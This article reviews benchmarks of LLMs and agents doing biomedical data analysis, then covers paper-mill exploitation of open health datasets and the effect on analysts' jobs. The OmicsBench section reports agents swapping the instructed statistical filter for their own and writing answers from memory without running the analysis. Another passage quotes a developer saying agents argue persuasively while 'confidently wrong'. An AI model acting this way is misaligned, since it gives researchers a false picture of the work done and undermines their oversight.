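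Wang, Danek and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?*, saw this difference when they let LLMs read the results of running their code and try again up to five times. The LLMs mostly fixed superficial errors, such as selecting columns that didn't exist or misusing a package. Wrong answers from working code became more common because many programs that had crashed now ran but failed the researchers' tests.

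Overall, self-correction raised the success rate from 34.3% to 45.5%, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds. An analyst with a new question might gain less, because the LLMs' feedback included results from the tests used to grade them, and a new question has no known answer to test against.

Agents can work out some things about data that nobody has told them. In BioMysteryBench, a standard test from the AI company Anthropic, the AI has to work out labels, such as a sample's origin, that researchers have removed from real biological data. In a 2026 ranking by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, even the model in 23rd place scored 65%. An agent with that skill might well spot a mislabelled sample if asked to check for one.

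### Does it help to plan before coding?

Wang and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in January 2026. They took 293 coding tasks from 39 published studies in a cancer research database, 128 of them in Python and 165 in R. Each task was one step of the original analysis, such as drawing a survival curve. They gave the LLM the question, a description of the tables, and any code the earlier steps required.

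The LLM's code counted as correct only if it passed every test the researchers wrote for the task. For example, if the question was how many patients were in the data, the code had to store the answer under a given name, and the test checked the number. This standard is stricter than the 2026 study's, which gave most of the points for code that ran.

With a plain prompt and one try, most LLMs solved 40% to 80% of the easy Python tasks but only 5% to 15% of the hard ones. Wang and colleagues found that adding worked examples or web searches made little difference, while hints from experts helped modestly. A step-by-step plan written by a person helped most, raising the success rate of OpenAI's 4o from 35.3% to 56.6%.

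The team then built an agent that writes the plan itself. According to BioDSA's project page, *DSWizard*, the agent first explores the data and drafts a plan in ordinary language, revising it until it is complete and unambiguous. It then writes the code, runs it and fixes the errors. Live Science reports that this approach raised accuracy from below 40% to 74%, and that a human researcher reviewed each plan before the AI wrote any code.

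It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the human review. BioDSA mentions no human reviewer and describes the agent checking for itself whether a plan is feasible. The agent could also run and correct its code, which an LLM with a single try can't do. Researchers would have to run the same agent with and without a human reviewer to measure what the review adds.

Human review still makes sense, because a doctor can read a plan without knowing how to read code. If the plan for the week-20 warning was to use each woman's last swab, the doctor could point out that the last swab might come from week 35. Wang, who co-wrote the study, told Live Science that the aim is to make the AI's reasoning and intermediate steps visible enough for researchers to supervise.

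The 74% figure also seems to depend on how the tasks are averaged. BioDSA lists success rates of 90% on 30 easy tasks and 76% on 38 medium ones. For the 60 hard tasks, it lists 48% in one place and 55% in another. The three groups total 128 tasks, which is the number of Python tasks, so the R tasks appear to be missing. If every task counts equally, the agent solved 66% or 69% of them, depending on which figure for the hard tasks is right. Averaging the success rates for the three difficulty levels gives 74% if the higher figure is right.

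Whichever figure is right, planning made the biggest difference on the hard tasks. A simpler planning method solved 48% of them, while none of the five methods that BioDSA lists without a separate planning stage solved more than 13%.

A good plan doesn't guarantee correct code, though. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers at University College London tested this with 27 runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on public data from a study of 7,802 eyes with a disease that damages central vision. In nine runs Claude proposed research questions, in nine it wrote a plan and carried it out, and in nine it followed a plan the researchers had written.

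All nine of the plans Claude wrote used the right statistical methods. But in seven of those runs, the code mishandled a cut-off and left out 184 of the 5,978 cases that belonged in the first analysis. Writing "more than" instead of "at least" causes this kind of error. The two most detailed plans led to the worst results. In one of those runs, the code included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan had excluded it.

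When the researchers supplied the plan, seven of the nine runs included the right cases, but the code often still used the injection count that the plan had ruled out. In one run, a mistake in dividing up the follow-up time raised the model's concordance, a measure similar to AUROC, from 0.749 to 0.867, which would have made the faulty model look better to someone who saw only the output.

Claude also copied a weakness of the original human analysis, which hadn't tested some of its statistical assumptions. When the researchers later asked for such checks, Claude checked for overlapping variables in 17 of 18 runs. The study is small and covers one dataset, but it suggests that people need to review the code as well as the plan, and to ask for the checks they want.

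### How does AI do against human competitors?

The closest parallel to the 2026 study is a classroom experiment at Duke University. In *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, Ma and Ji (2025) had 33 graduate students use OpenAI's o1 or o3 on six biomedical prediction contests from the website Kaggle. The students could write to the LLM only in ordinary language, to imitate people who can't program, but they could send it as many messages as they liked.

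The students' final programs produced valid predictions in 95% of cases, compared with about two-thirds for the four LLMs that worked at all in the 2026 study. The students used somewhat stronger models, but the chance to fix errors probably mattered more. Their most common tactic was to paste in error messages and ask for a correction.

Most of the AI solutions ranked between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the human entrants, so AI again did about as well as a typical competitor. The ranks make the gap to the winners look larger than it was, because the top human scores were so close together that a tiny difference in accuracy could move an entry many places.

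Pasting in error messages got the code to run but didn't significantly improve its rank. Self-refinement, in which a student told the LLM that its solution wasn't good enough and asked for a better one without suggesting how, did significantly improve it. When Ma and Ji tried this with three other LLMs, the second version beat the first in nearly 90% of cases. One more prompt might therefore have improved the accuracy of the LLMs' models in the 2026 study, at least on the blood and placental data. It might have helped less on the bacterial data, where most human teams had also found little signal, even with several attempts.

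All six contests used small, tidy tables. Ma and Ji also tried o3 on six harder contests involving medical scans, brain recordings, and the structure of molecules, where it beat only about 20% of the human entrants. The students had also used o3, so most of the drop in performance must come from the tasks.

The best method also depended on the data. In the classroom contests, programs did best with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Programs that used regression tended to do worse. But on the placental data, which had hundreds of thousands of measurements per sample, a form of regression beat every human team. An LLM that always uses the same method will therefore do well on some datasets and badly on others.

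Results can vary even within one kind of data. In *Benchmarking large language models for cell-free RNA diagnostic biomarker discovery*, Gaudio, Bliss and colleagues had LLMs build diagnostic tests from RNA that circulates in the blood. One LLM came close to conventional methods at distinguishing Kawasaki disease from multisystem inflammatory syndrome, two inflammatory illnesses in children. Performance was lower for tuberculosis and chronic fatigue syndrome.

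The most impressive improvements on human methods come from systems that write many versions of a program and keep the best. In one that Google researchers described in September 2025, an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program, and a search procedure uses each version's score to decide which to develop further. The system produced 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made ones on a public leaderboard, and 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions more accurately than the combined forecast published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Agentomics*, which appeared in July 2026, presents another agent that develops prediction models for biomedical data on its own.

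A search like this should suit the DREAM tasks, because each has a single score to improve. But the system will optimize only what the score measures, and a model with a low overall RMSE on placental data can still make consistent errors in complicated pregnancies. A person would have to change the score to penalize those errors.

### How do agents do on whole studies?

Research usually involves more than fitting one model to one table. BixBench, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse and its collaborators, is somewhat closer to real work. It has 205 questions that an agent must answer by analysing real biological data. In September 2026, the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) reported the best score so far, 82.4% (169 of 205), for a system its authors had built. The next-best system in its comparison scored 7.3 percentage points lower.

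*BioAgent Bench* (January 2026) also reports high success rates when leading agents run standard analyses from start to finish. But the agents chose files by superficial clues, did little to check their inputs, and were easily distracted by irrelevant material.

Koch and colleagues set a much longer task. They chose 20 published studies and gave agents the research objective, instructions on methods and the raw data for each. The data averaged 67 gigabytes per study. The agents had to produce 138 results in all, such as tables of which genes were more active in one group than in another. A result passed if it was close enough to the published one to keep its main biological meaning, and experts helped set that threshold.

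The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48%. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Scores fell to 10% on the studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data. Of the agents' results that were one or two analysis steps from the raw data, 36% passed, compared with 24% of those three or more steps away.

Errors in long analyses add up quickly. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and every step depends on the one before, it will complete seven steps correctly only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). A small improvement in reliability, to 98% per step, raises that figure to 87%.

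Many of the weaker agents never got far enough for that to matter. Koch and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring attempts were about twice as likely as the average attempt to stop early or get stuck repeating the same failed step.

Shaked and Nagisetty (2026), in *OmicsBench*, ran a test closer to how a scientist works with an assistant. They split 97 analyses into 662 smaller requests and gave them to the agent one at a time, in the same session. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.57 out of 1. Its average rose to 0.67 when the researchers told it that an answer was wrong and allowed up to two more tries. This feedback improved every model's score, by at most 0.13.

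The most common failure was returning far too many or far too few results, for example because the agent had replaced the statistical filter in the instructions with its own. Such code still runs without errors. Some agents skipped the analysis and wrote whole answers from memory.

Even newer models are less reliable when they answer from memory than when they analyze data. In *Benchmarking large language models for extracting biobank-derived insights into health and disease*, Corpas and Iacoangeli (2026) asked six LLMs about research on UK Biobank, a health database of more than 500,000 people. When asked about the most cited papers, the best LLM matched a fifth of the reference list, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched none of it.

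### Can LLMs predict what happens in a cell?

A test at the University of Virginia produced much lower scores than most of the coding tests, but it measured a different ability. The university's announcement, *Test of Large Language Models Reveals Promise, Pitfalls for Biomedical Research* (Barney, 2026), describes how Jeff Saucerman's team asked versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude to map the signalling networks of heart cells. These networks are the chains of chemical reactions through which a cell responds to its surroundings. Scientists normally assemble these maps by hand from published experiments.

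The LLMs found up to 65% of the reactions that human experts had identified. They did better on signals common to most cells than on those specific to certain heart cells. Predictions of how a disruption, such as a drug or mutation, would affect the network were right only 6% to 33% of the time.

A map that includes most of the reactions can still give mostly wrong predictions, because an effect has to pass through several reactions in a row. If it passes through three, and each has a 65% chance of being on the map, the map contains the whole chain only 27% of the time (0.65³). Real networks have alternative routes, so this is a rough guide.

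These results don't contradict the 2026 study. Its LLMs didn't need biological knowledge of how a placenta ages, because they wrote code that learned the pattern from data on nearly 2,000 placentas. The Virginia team tested the biological knowledge in the LLMs themselves. Researchers would need that knowledge to work out why a model's predictions succeed or fail, or to choose the next experiment.

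### Why do the scores differ?

| Test | Published | What the AI had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, as reported by Live Science | January 2026 | One step of a published analysis | 74% |
| Ma and Ji | December 2025 | Build a prediction model, with a student's help | Mostly 25th to 75th percentile of human entrants |
| BixBench, in the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* | September 2026 | Answer a question by analysing data | 82.4% |
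| BixBench3, by Koch and colleagues | August 2026 | Reproduce a study's results from raw data | 48% |
| OmicsBench, by Shaked and Nagisetty | October 2026 | Carry out a series of linked requests | 57%, or 67% with feedback |
| Signalling networks, reported by Barney | September 2026 | Predict how heart cells respond to disruption | 33% |

Better models explain much of the improvement over time. Koch and colleagues write that agents can now carry out many analyses in sequence, each comparable to the single analyses that challenged models in BixBench a year earlier. But scores in the second half of 2026 still range from 33% to over 80%. The low scores on BixBench3 and OmicsBench come from some of the strongest models then available, so the length and difficulty of the tasks must account for much of the gap.

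Scores also depend on the grading method. BixBench can be run with open or multiple-choice answers. For open answers, another LLM compares the agent's answer with an expert's. In the multiple-choice version, *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) explains, a second LLM reads the agent's work and picks the closest option. A vague or slightly wrong answer can still earn the point, so multiple-choice scores aren't comparable with open-answer scores.

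Shaked and Nagisetty give partial credit, which makes their results look better than a strict pass mark would. The models' average scores without feedback ranged from 0.43 to 0.57. But with a pass mark of 0.7 and the multiple-choice requests left out, the models passed only 15% to 24% of requests on the first attempt.

Strict scoring can also penalise good work. Claude Opus 5 scored 41% on BixBench3, partly because it put some of its results in the wrong format. In the eye study, a grader that compared only the numbers would have marked several of Claude's runs wrong, because they gave a hazard ratio of 1.075 where the published figure was 1.434. A hazard ratio is the factor by which the rate of an event changes, in this case for each step up in vision at the start of treatment. Claude calculated it per letter on the eye chart, while the human researchers used steps of five letters. Raising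 1.075 to the fifth power gives 1.44, so the two results are almost the same.

A program that fails a test can still be useful. Wang and colleagues found that many of the incorrect programs needed only small edits. When they gave five medical researchers a platform for working with LLMs, about 80% of the code in the researchers' submitted solutions came from the AI.

None of the benchmarks tests whether an agent can choose a question worth asking. Koch and colleagues had to specify the methods, because a different but valid method would have produced results that didn't match the published ones. In the eye study, however, Claude suggested 18 research questions, which two graders gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance but only 3.0 for novelty. The most original questions tended to need information that wasn't in the data.

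Developers who use agents on scientific software have found a similar limit. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct. Philip Ewels, who led one of the projects, warned that the agents argue persuasively even when they are "confidently wrong", so people can easily overlook their mistakes. He built a separate set of tests and never let the AI assess its own work.

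### Why do the tests go out of date so quickly?

Ethan Goh, a physician and researcher at Stanford University, told Live Science that health care still has no standard benchmarks for AI. He said that benchmarks are expensive to produce and that most commercial models soon beat the few that exist. His team hopes to develop such standards by the end of 2026.

The tests in this field support his view. Wang and colleagues wrote and checked all 293 tasks by hand, which they say kept them from including more studies. Running a test can also be expensive. The 260 attempts in BixBench3 cost an average of $43 each, or about $11,000 in total, not including the experts' time. By December 2026, newer models had already overtaken the ones BixBench3 tested.

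Shaked and Nagisetty released only 3 of their benchmark's 97 tasks so that the benchmark would remain useful for testing future models. They cut the cost of writing tasks by having an AI agent draft them from published papers and human experts review and edit the drafts.

Repeating the 2026 study with current agents would take much less work than building a new benchmark, because the data, the task descriptions and the human teams' scores already exist. But the papers on all three competitions are now public, so newer models could have learned the winning methods from them.

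## What can go wrong when AI makes health-data analysis easy?

In UCSF's press release, Gadye called misleading results "a persistent problem" but gave no examples. Misleading results are hardest to catch when the code runs without an error. Sarwal and colleagues found no data leakage in the LLMs' working code, but they had given the LLMs clean data and told them which samples to use for testing. Someone who downloads an open dataset and asks a chatbot to analyse it has no competition organisers to clean the data and choose the test samples first.

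Papers based on open health datasets have multiplied since 2022, and many have basic statistical faults. AI has probably contributed to the increase, but nobody has measured how much.

### Errors that produce no error message

A model can learn to predict the wrong outcome. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pregnancies, of which 100 ended preterm. Another 50 women moved away before giving birth, and the database stores their gestational age at birth as 0. Code that labels every birth before 37 weeks as preterm will count 150 preterm births, a third of them false. The test set contains the same mistake, so a model that learns to recognise women who move away may score well on it.

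Patients can also end up in both the training set and the test set. The overlap is less obvious when analysts add artificial cases of a rare outcome, made by blending real ones, before splitting the data. Some artificial patients in the test set are then near-copies of people in the training set. The undated project page *Predicting stroke occurrence* reports that more than nine published papers on one stroke dataset made this mistake. When the page's author split the data first, the model did worse.

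Some variables reveal the outcome because their values aren't final until after the birth. One that is easy to miss is the total number of antenatal appointments, since a woman who gives birth at 32 weeks has had fewer than one who gives birth at 40. A model can use that total to identify preterm births in old records, but this doesn't help a doctor at week 20, when neither woman has had her later appointments.

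The fourth error is to try many models and report the best. The early preterm test set in the 2026 study had 13 cases and 135 other pregnancies. If a model has learned nothing, its AUROC on a test set of that size will typically miss 0.5 by about

√((13 + 135 + 1) / (12 × 13 × 135)) = 0.084

If a researcher asks an LLM for 20 different models, and all of them are worthless with unrelated scores, the best will on average be 1.87 of these typical deviations above 0.5, an AUROC of 0.66. The best of 100 will average 0.71, close to the median of 0.73 for the published preterm birth models that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. On a new group of women, that model would do no better than guessing. Real models fitted to the same data tend to make similar predictions, so the inflation would usually be smaller. But an LLM can write 100 models in an afternoon, which would take weeks by hand.

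Survey analyses can go wrong in a similar way when they ignore how participants were sampled. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), examines people in clusters from a limited number of places. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 participants provide less information than 1,000 people picked at random from the whole country. The standard regression command in R or Python runs without the survey's design variables, but CDC (2026) warns that analysts who leave them out will overestimate their precision and may report differences between groups that aren't there. For example, if clustering doubles the variance of an estimate, a p value calculated as 0.02 without accounting for clustering should be 0.10.

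### Patients nobody can trace

Even a carefully coded model can't be trusted if the patients in its data may not exist. Alexander Gibson, a PhD student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking for datasets on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload data, when he noticed that some popular ones had no stated source. He and the statistician Adrian Barnett investigated two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes. In their February 2026 preprint, they counted 124 peer-reviewed papers with prediction models built on these data. The count was 125 in the final version, *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, published in June (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026).

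Neither dataset includes information on when, where, why or how it was collected. Both contain thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). Real patients skip tests and leave questions blank, so a nearly complete table is suspicious. The duplicates can also put the same "patient" in both the training and test sets. Barnett's team suspects the data could be fabricated, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026). The team hasn't proved this, and formally concludes that nobody can verify the data.

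Some of the models seem to have reached patients. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three were in clinical use, and a medical device patent cites another. Retraction Watch describes one paper that named a hospital in Indonesia where doctors would use the model, and another whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. Eleven more became computer or phone tools, and two stroke risk calculators were still online when The Medical Republic published *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

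These papers often presented their data as real. Several gave a source for the stroke data, but they named different ones, including clinics in Bangladesh and the World Health Organization. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author defended the data by listing 25 other articles that had used them. The journal later retracted that paper. In July, QUT (2026) put the total at seven retractions, so more than 110 of the papers have not been retracted. Another 86 review articles cite the models, and Barnett compares this to laundering, since few readers of a review check the original data.

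Kaggle told Retraction Watch that the datasets don't break its rules, and that synthetic data on the site are for testing software, not for medical decisions. Testing software is a reasonable use for such data. The researchers, reviewers and editors who treated the data as evidence about patients were mostly at fault.

Nobody has shown that an LLM wrote the code or the papers in this case, so it isn't evidence against LLMs. But an LLM would make the same mistake easier to make. It can write a working analysis from a user's description of a table with a column called "stroke", whether or not the people in the table are real.

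### The flood of papers from open data

NHANES data are genuine, and good researchers have used them for decades. The survey aims to recruit about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle, and the 2021–2023 data have more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free R and Python packages can do it automatically.

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that used NHANES to link one factor to one health condition, such as vitamin D to depression. About four a year were published from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

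Such papers have the same statistical problem as the 20 worthless models. If someone tested each of 700 variables against depression, and none had any real connection to it, about 35 would still pass the usual threshold of p below 0.05. A team that tests many factors at once is supposed to correct for this, but no one makes that correction when 28 teams each publish one factor.

Suchak and colleagues made the correction themselves for the 28 papers on depression. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which ranks the p values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

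adjusted p = p × 28 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) / rank

The sum in brackets is about 3.93. Inflammatory bowel disease, ranked 13th with a p value of 0.002, has an adjusted p value of 0.017 and is still significant. Muscle mass, ranked 15th with a p value of 0.008, rises to 0.059 and is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant after the correction. The right number of tests to correct for is debatable. 28 is probably too low, since it leaves out every factor that someone tested and didn't publish.

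Many papers also used only part of the data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, 10 left out years that were available. Two of them linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data existed for 1999–2020. Choosing the years after seeing the results is another way to try many analyses and report the best.

Some papers are near-copies of each other. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) identified 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as at least one other paper. Six papers in a single year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. Repetition can make a weak result look strong. In one careful NHANES analysis, the link between vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet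 quality and whether people could afford enough food. Three simpler papers reported the link, and together they had 30 citations, while the careful paper had two.

The problem has spread well beyond NHANES. *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns in research*, by some of the same researchers, covers CDC WONDER, a public collection of American health statistics. In the latest overall count, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health datasets and found that nine showed signs of exploitation by paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fake papers to people who want to be listed as authors.

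| Papers counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| One-factor NHANES papers (Suchak and colleagues) | About 4 a year, 2014–2021 | 190 in 2024, to 9 October |
| Redundant NHANES papers (Maupin and colleagues) | 12 in 2022 | 198 in 2024 |
| All papers using CDC WONDER | 88 in 2021 | 1,223 in 2025 |
| All papers using the nine datasets (Spick and colleagues) | 7,655 in 2022 | 23,005 in 2025 |

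The 2025 total for the nine datasets was 11,577 papers higher than the earlier trend would predict. These additional papers aren't all bad, since the last two rows of the table include every paper that used the data, including careful ones.

### Is AI the cause?

The evidence that AI caused the surge is circumstantial, mainly that the steepest growth came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. But something else must have started the rise, because the number of one-factor NHANES papers had already jumped from about four a year to 33 in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last few weeks.

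Several things besides AI could explain the growth in these papers. The free software packages make the analysis quick with or without an LLM. Paper mills existed before ChatGPT, and so did the pressure on doctors and academics to publish. The researchers who studied the CDC WONDER papers suspect that junior doctors competing for training posts are behind much of the growth in that group. They read 40 of the papers at random and found the same statistical method and almost the same paragraph on limitations in all of them, although the author lists were completely different. A shared template could produce those similarities without any AI.

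Maupin and colleagues used LLMs to rewrite published NHANES papers as three "new" ones with altered numbers. Each took about two hours, including correcting mistakes. A leading plagiarism checker gave them overall similarity scores of 14% to 26%, and no single source accounted for more than the 5% that usually raises concern. So a paper mill could use LLMs this way, but we can't tell from three test papers how many published papers were written that way. Spick and colleagues say only that growing evidence links the surge "in part" to AI-assisted and formulaic methods.

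Well-meaning researchers can publish weak papers too. Maupin and colleagues describe "epistemic trespassing", in which researchers use an LLM to write statistical code for a field they barely know, then find a significant result but can't tell whether it is new or makes sense. Adi Tarca predicted that researchers who know little data science will need fewer collaborators. The downside is that they may work without the person who would have known that diet explains the vitamin D result.

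Ifargan and colleagues built data-to-paper, a platform that guides LLMs through the whole process from annotating data to writing a complete research paper. Xi (2026) writes in *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated the ability to generate accurate research manuscripts* that the platform was reliable on simpler tasks, but that human intervention remained critical as the data became more complex. Studies that link one factor to one disease are about as simple as health research gets, so the papers that are easiest to automate may be the kind journals already have too many of.

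### What would catch these errors?

Researchers and journals have proposed many checks, but each catches only some errors. The table shows which of the four errors described above each of the main checks would catch.

| Error | A check that should catch it | A check that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values counted as preterm births | Reading the code, or comparing the preterm rate with the hospital's own figures | A locked test set, if its labels have the same fault |
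| Near-copies of patients in both sets | Reading the code, or testing on another hospital's patients | Registering the plan, if it doesn't say when to split the data |
| A variable not final until after the birth | A plan that states when the prediction will be made | A locked test set from the same records |
| Best of many models reported | A registered plan, or a test set that can be used only once | Sharing the code for only the final model |

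Registering an analysis means publishing the plan before seeing the results, so that anyone can see whether the researchers tested one factor or 700. This works less well for data that are already public, because researchers can run the analysis first and register it afterwards. Suchak and colleagues therefore want data providers to issue account numbers that authors must quote in their papers. Researchers already have to apply for access to UK Biobank, a large British health database, but it is still one of the nine datasets listed as showing signs of exploitation, so an application process alone doesn't keep paper mills out.

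With a locked test set, someone other than the researchers holds the answers, as in the DREAM challenges. This is the best defence against choosing a model that scored well by chance, if each team gets only one try.

The main reporting standard for prediction models is the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues. It lists what a paper should report about its data, methods and results. Gibson's team checked both Kaggle datasets against nine of its items, all on where data come from, and both scored zero. An editor with the same list could have rejected the papers in minutes. But few researchers seem to use it. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* reviewed 86 studies and found one that said it followed TRIPOD+AI and two that followed the older version, TRIPOD. Some of the studies may be older than TRIPOD+AI, which came out in 2024, but that doesn't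 explain why only 34 had made their code public.

*Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, will no longer consider studies based only on NHANES without additional research. PLOS describes its own policy more mildly, saying that submissions must meet common standards on the research question and the age of the data, and should include the STROBE reporting checklist for observational studies. The *Journal of Global Health* requires authors who use open data to answer questions about five aspects of their analysis. In NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, Rumi Chunara, who sometimes uses public data in her research, calls the new policies reasonable. She says such checklists take a lot of time but "make for good-quality work".

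Checklists may not work for long, because an LLM can fill them in too. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* raises this doubt about the *Journal of Global Health*'s questions. Restricting one dataset can also push paper mills to another. The CDC WONDER researchers suggest this may explain some of the growth in CDC WONDER's use in 2025.

The restrictions burden honest researchers, especially those who can't afford to collect their own data. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, argue that open data help to prevent misconduct but can be exploited, so they need safeguards. Requiring proof of where data came from seems a better first step than rejecting whole categories of papers. This would have stopped the Kaggle papers without affecting anyone who uses a properly documented dataset. Stopping the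 NHANES papers requires statistical reviewers and a search for duplicates instead.

### People make these mistakes too

Ian McCulloh, the Johns Hopkins computer scientist, told Live Science that people tend to assume AI makes errors while playing down their own. He thinks AI only has to be better than people, not perfect. He described a consulting client who complained that AI missed 15% of cases, without realising that his employees missed 25%.

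The figures are an anecdote about an unnamed task, but human analysts' record in medical prediction supports his general point. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* cites an assessment of 152 machine learning models that rated 87% of the analyses at high risk of bias. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published more than 1,000 papers on detecting the disease from chest X-rays with AI models. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* uses them as an example of what happens when researchers neglect basic safeguards. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (2023), researchers compared the AUROCs in published abstracts with the smooth spread they would expect. They concluded that some were too high because of "hacking", or adjusting an analysis until the score looks good, a practice that predates LLMs but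 that LLMs make faster.

So the fair comparison for an LLM's code is with what the same researcher would have done without the LLM, not with flawless code. Nobody has made that comparison for leakage and the other silent errors on the DREAM data.

A lower error rate can still leave more errors in the literature. With McCulloh's figures, people who did 100 analyses without AI would get 25 wrong. If AI made analysis so easy that they did 1,000, they would get 150 wrong. They would also get 850 right instead of 75, which would be a great gain if readers could tell which were right. Readers depend on peer reviewers for much of that checking, and although AI has made papers quicker to write, journals don't have ten times as many reviewers.

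## Should people who analyse health data worry about their jobs?

People starting a career in health data analysis have good reason to worry, especially if they expect to be paid for writing routine code. Experienced analysts have less reason, at least for now. ZeroHedge warned health data analysts without giving any employment figures. The number of data scientists in the United States was still growing in 2025, but graduates in subjects exposed to AI are finding it harder to get a first job. It isn't clear how much of that is due to AI.

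### What the job consists of

Programming is a smaller part of the work than the headlines suggest. *Statisticians*, a careers page from Arizona State University, ranks 18 tasks by how often statisticians do them. Developing software or programs is 13th. The top three are interpreting data, evaluating the methods used to obtain them, and deciding whether a statistical method suits the question. The ranking understates coding somewhat, because statisticians also write code for other tasks on the list, such as preparing data.

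The table divides a biomedical data scientist's job into eight tasks.

| Task | Who did it in the 2026 study | What AI systems could do by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Competition organisers and the authors | Suggest sensible questions, but few original ones |
| Getting access to data | Organisers, who had made the data public | Download public data, but not take responsibility for restricted data |
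| Cleaning the data | Mostly organisers | Process raw data, with many errors |
| Writing the code | LLMs | Write it, run it and repair it |
| Choosing a model | LLMs | Compare many models and keep the best |
| Checking the work | Two authors with programming expertise | Fix crashes, but miss many errors that produce no message |
| Interpreting the result | The authors | Draft an explanation for an expert to review |
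| Answering for the result | The authors | Nothing, since a person or institution is responsible |

The LLMs in the 2026 study took over two of the eight tasks. Newer systems can do part of five others.

But counting rows can't show how many jobs will be lost. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics rates each occupation's exposure to AI by combining five measures of what AI could do or is already doing. The Bureau warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a high rating doesn't mean employment will fall. One problem is that the measures treat tasks as independent. An analyst who cleaned the data herself may remember an oddity in one hospital's records, which helps her spot a wrong result later. If AI cleans the data, checking the results gets harder. The ratings are also dated, because three of the five measures assume AI is no better than it was in mid-2023.

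### The case for the warning

Sarwal and colleagues designed their prompts to "mirror a typical workflow of a bioinformatician". Using them, a master's student and a high school student got code that did about as well as the typical competition team. An employer could reasonably conclude that one experienced analyst with AI can do work that used to take a group.

The students had unusually good supervision, and the competition teams were not employees whose jobs were at stake. But the best AI agents can now complete some tasks that take people two working days. A new analyst's assignments, such as fitting a standard model to a prepared table, often take less time than that.

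Someone must still answer for errors, but one person can do so for many analyses. If a model misjudges patients' risk, a hospital needs a person who can explain what went wrong, and a journal needs an author who can defend the data. Suppose an analysis takes 30 hours to write and 6 hours to check. If AI does the writing, an analyst can check six analyses in the time that one used to take. The employer then needs only one analyst for every six it had before, unless it wants more analyses.

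### Would cheaper analysis create more work?

It could, if demand rises faster than the time per analysis falls. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of an analysis falls in line with the hours it takes, and the elasticity stays constant, then

new total hours / old total hours = *h*^(1 − *e*)

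Here *h* is the new time per analysis as a share of the old, and *e* is the elasticity. If AI halves the time, *h* is 0.5:

| Elasticity | Change in total hours of work |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% fewer |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | 41% more |

So the argument depends on a number that nobody seems to have measured for health data. Sarwal and colleagues write that "too much data, too few experts" has long held back biology and medicine, which is a reason to think the number is high. If datasets are going unanalysed for lack of experts, cheaper analysis should create a lot of new work. But the two papers they cite for the shortage date from 2019 and 2023, before LLMs could do much of this work, so the shortage may already be smaller.

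The elasticity probably also differs between kinds of research. When someone reanalyses an existing dataset, the analyst's time is most of the cost, and halving that time could make many more projects worthwhile. In a new study of pregnant women, most of the money goes on recruiting them and collecting samples. If analysis is 10% of the budget, halving its cost makes the study only 5% cheaper, which is unlikely to persuade a funder to pay for many more studies.

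More analyses don't necessarily mean more jobs for analysts, because a doctor can get the code from a chatbot and do the analysis without hiring anyone.

Recent employment figures for other office work are discouraging. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports figures from Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group. He studied core white-collar industries, which employ about a fifth of American workers. Their output kept growing after November 2022 while their employment fell by 1.9%. AI can't have started that decline, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only that month. But the figures show that an industry can produce more for years without employing more people.

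### What do the official figures show?

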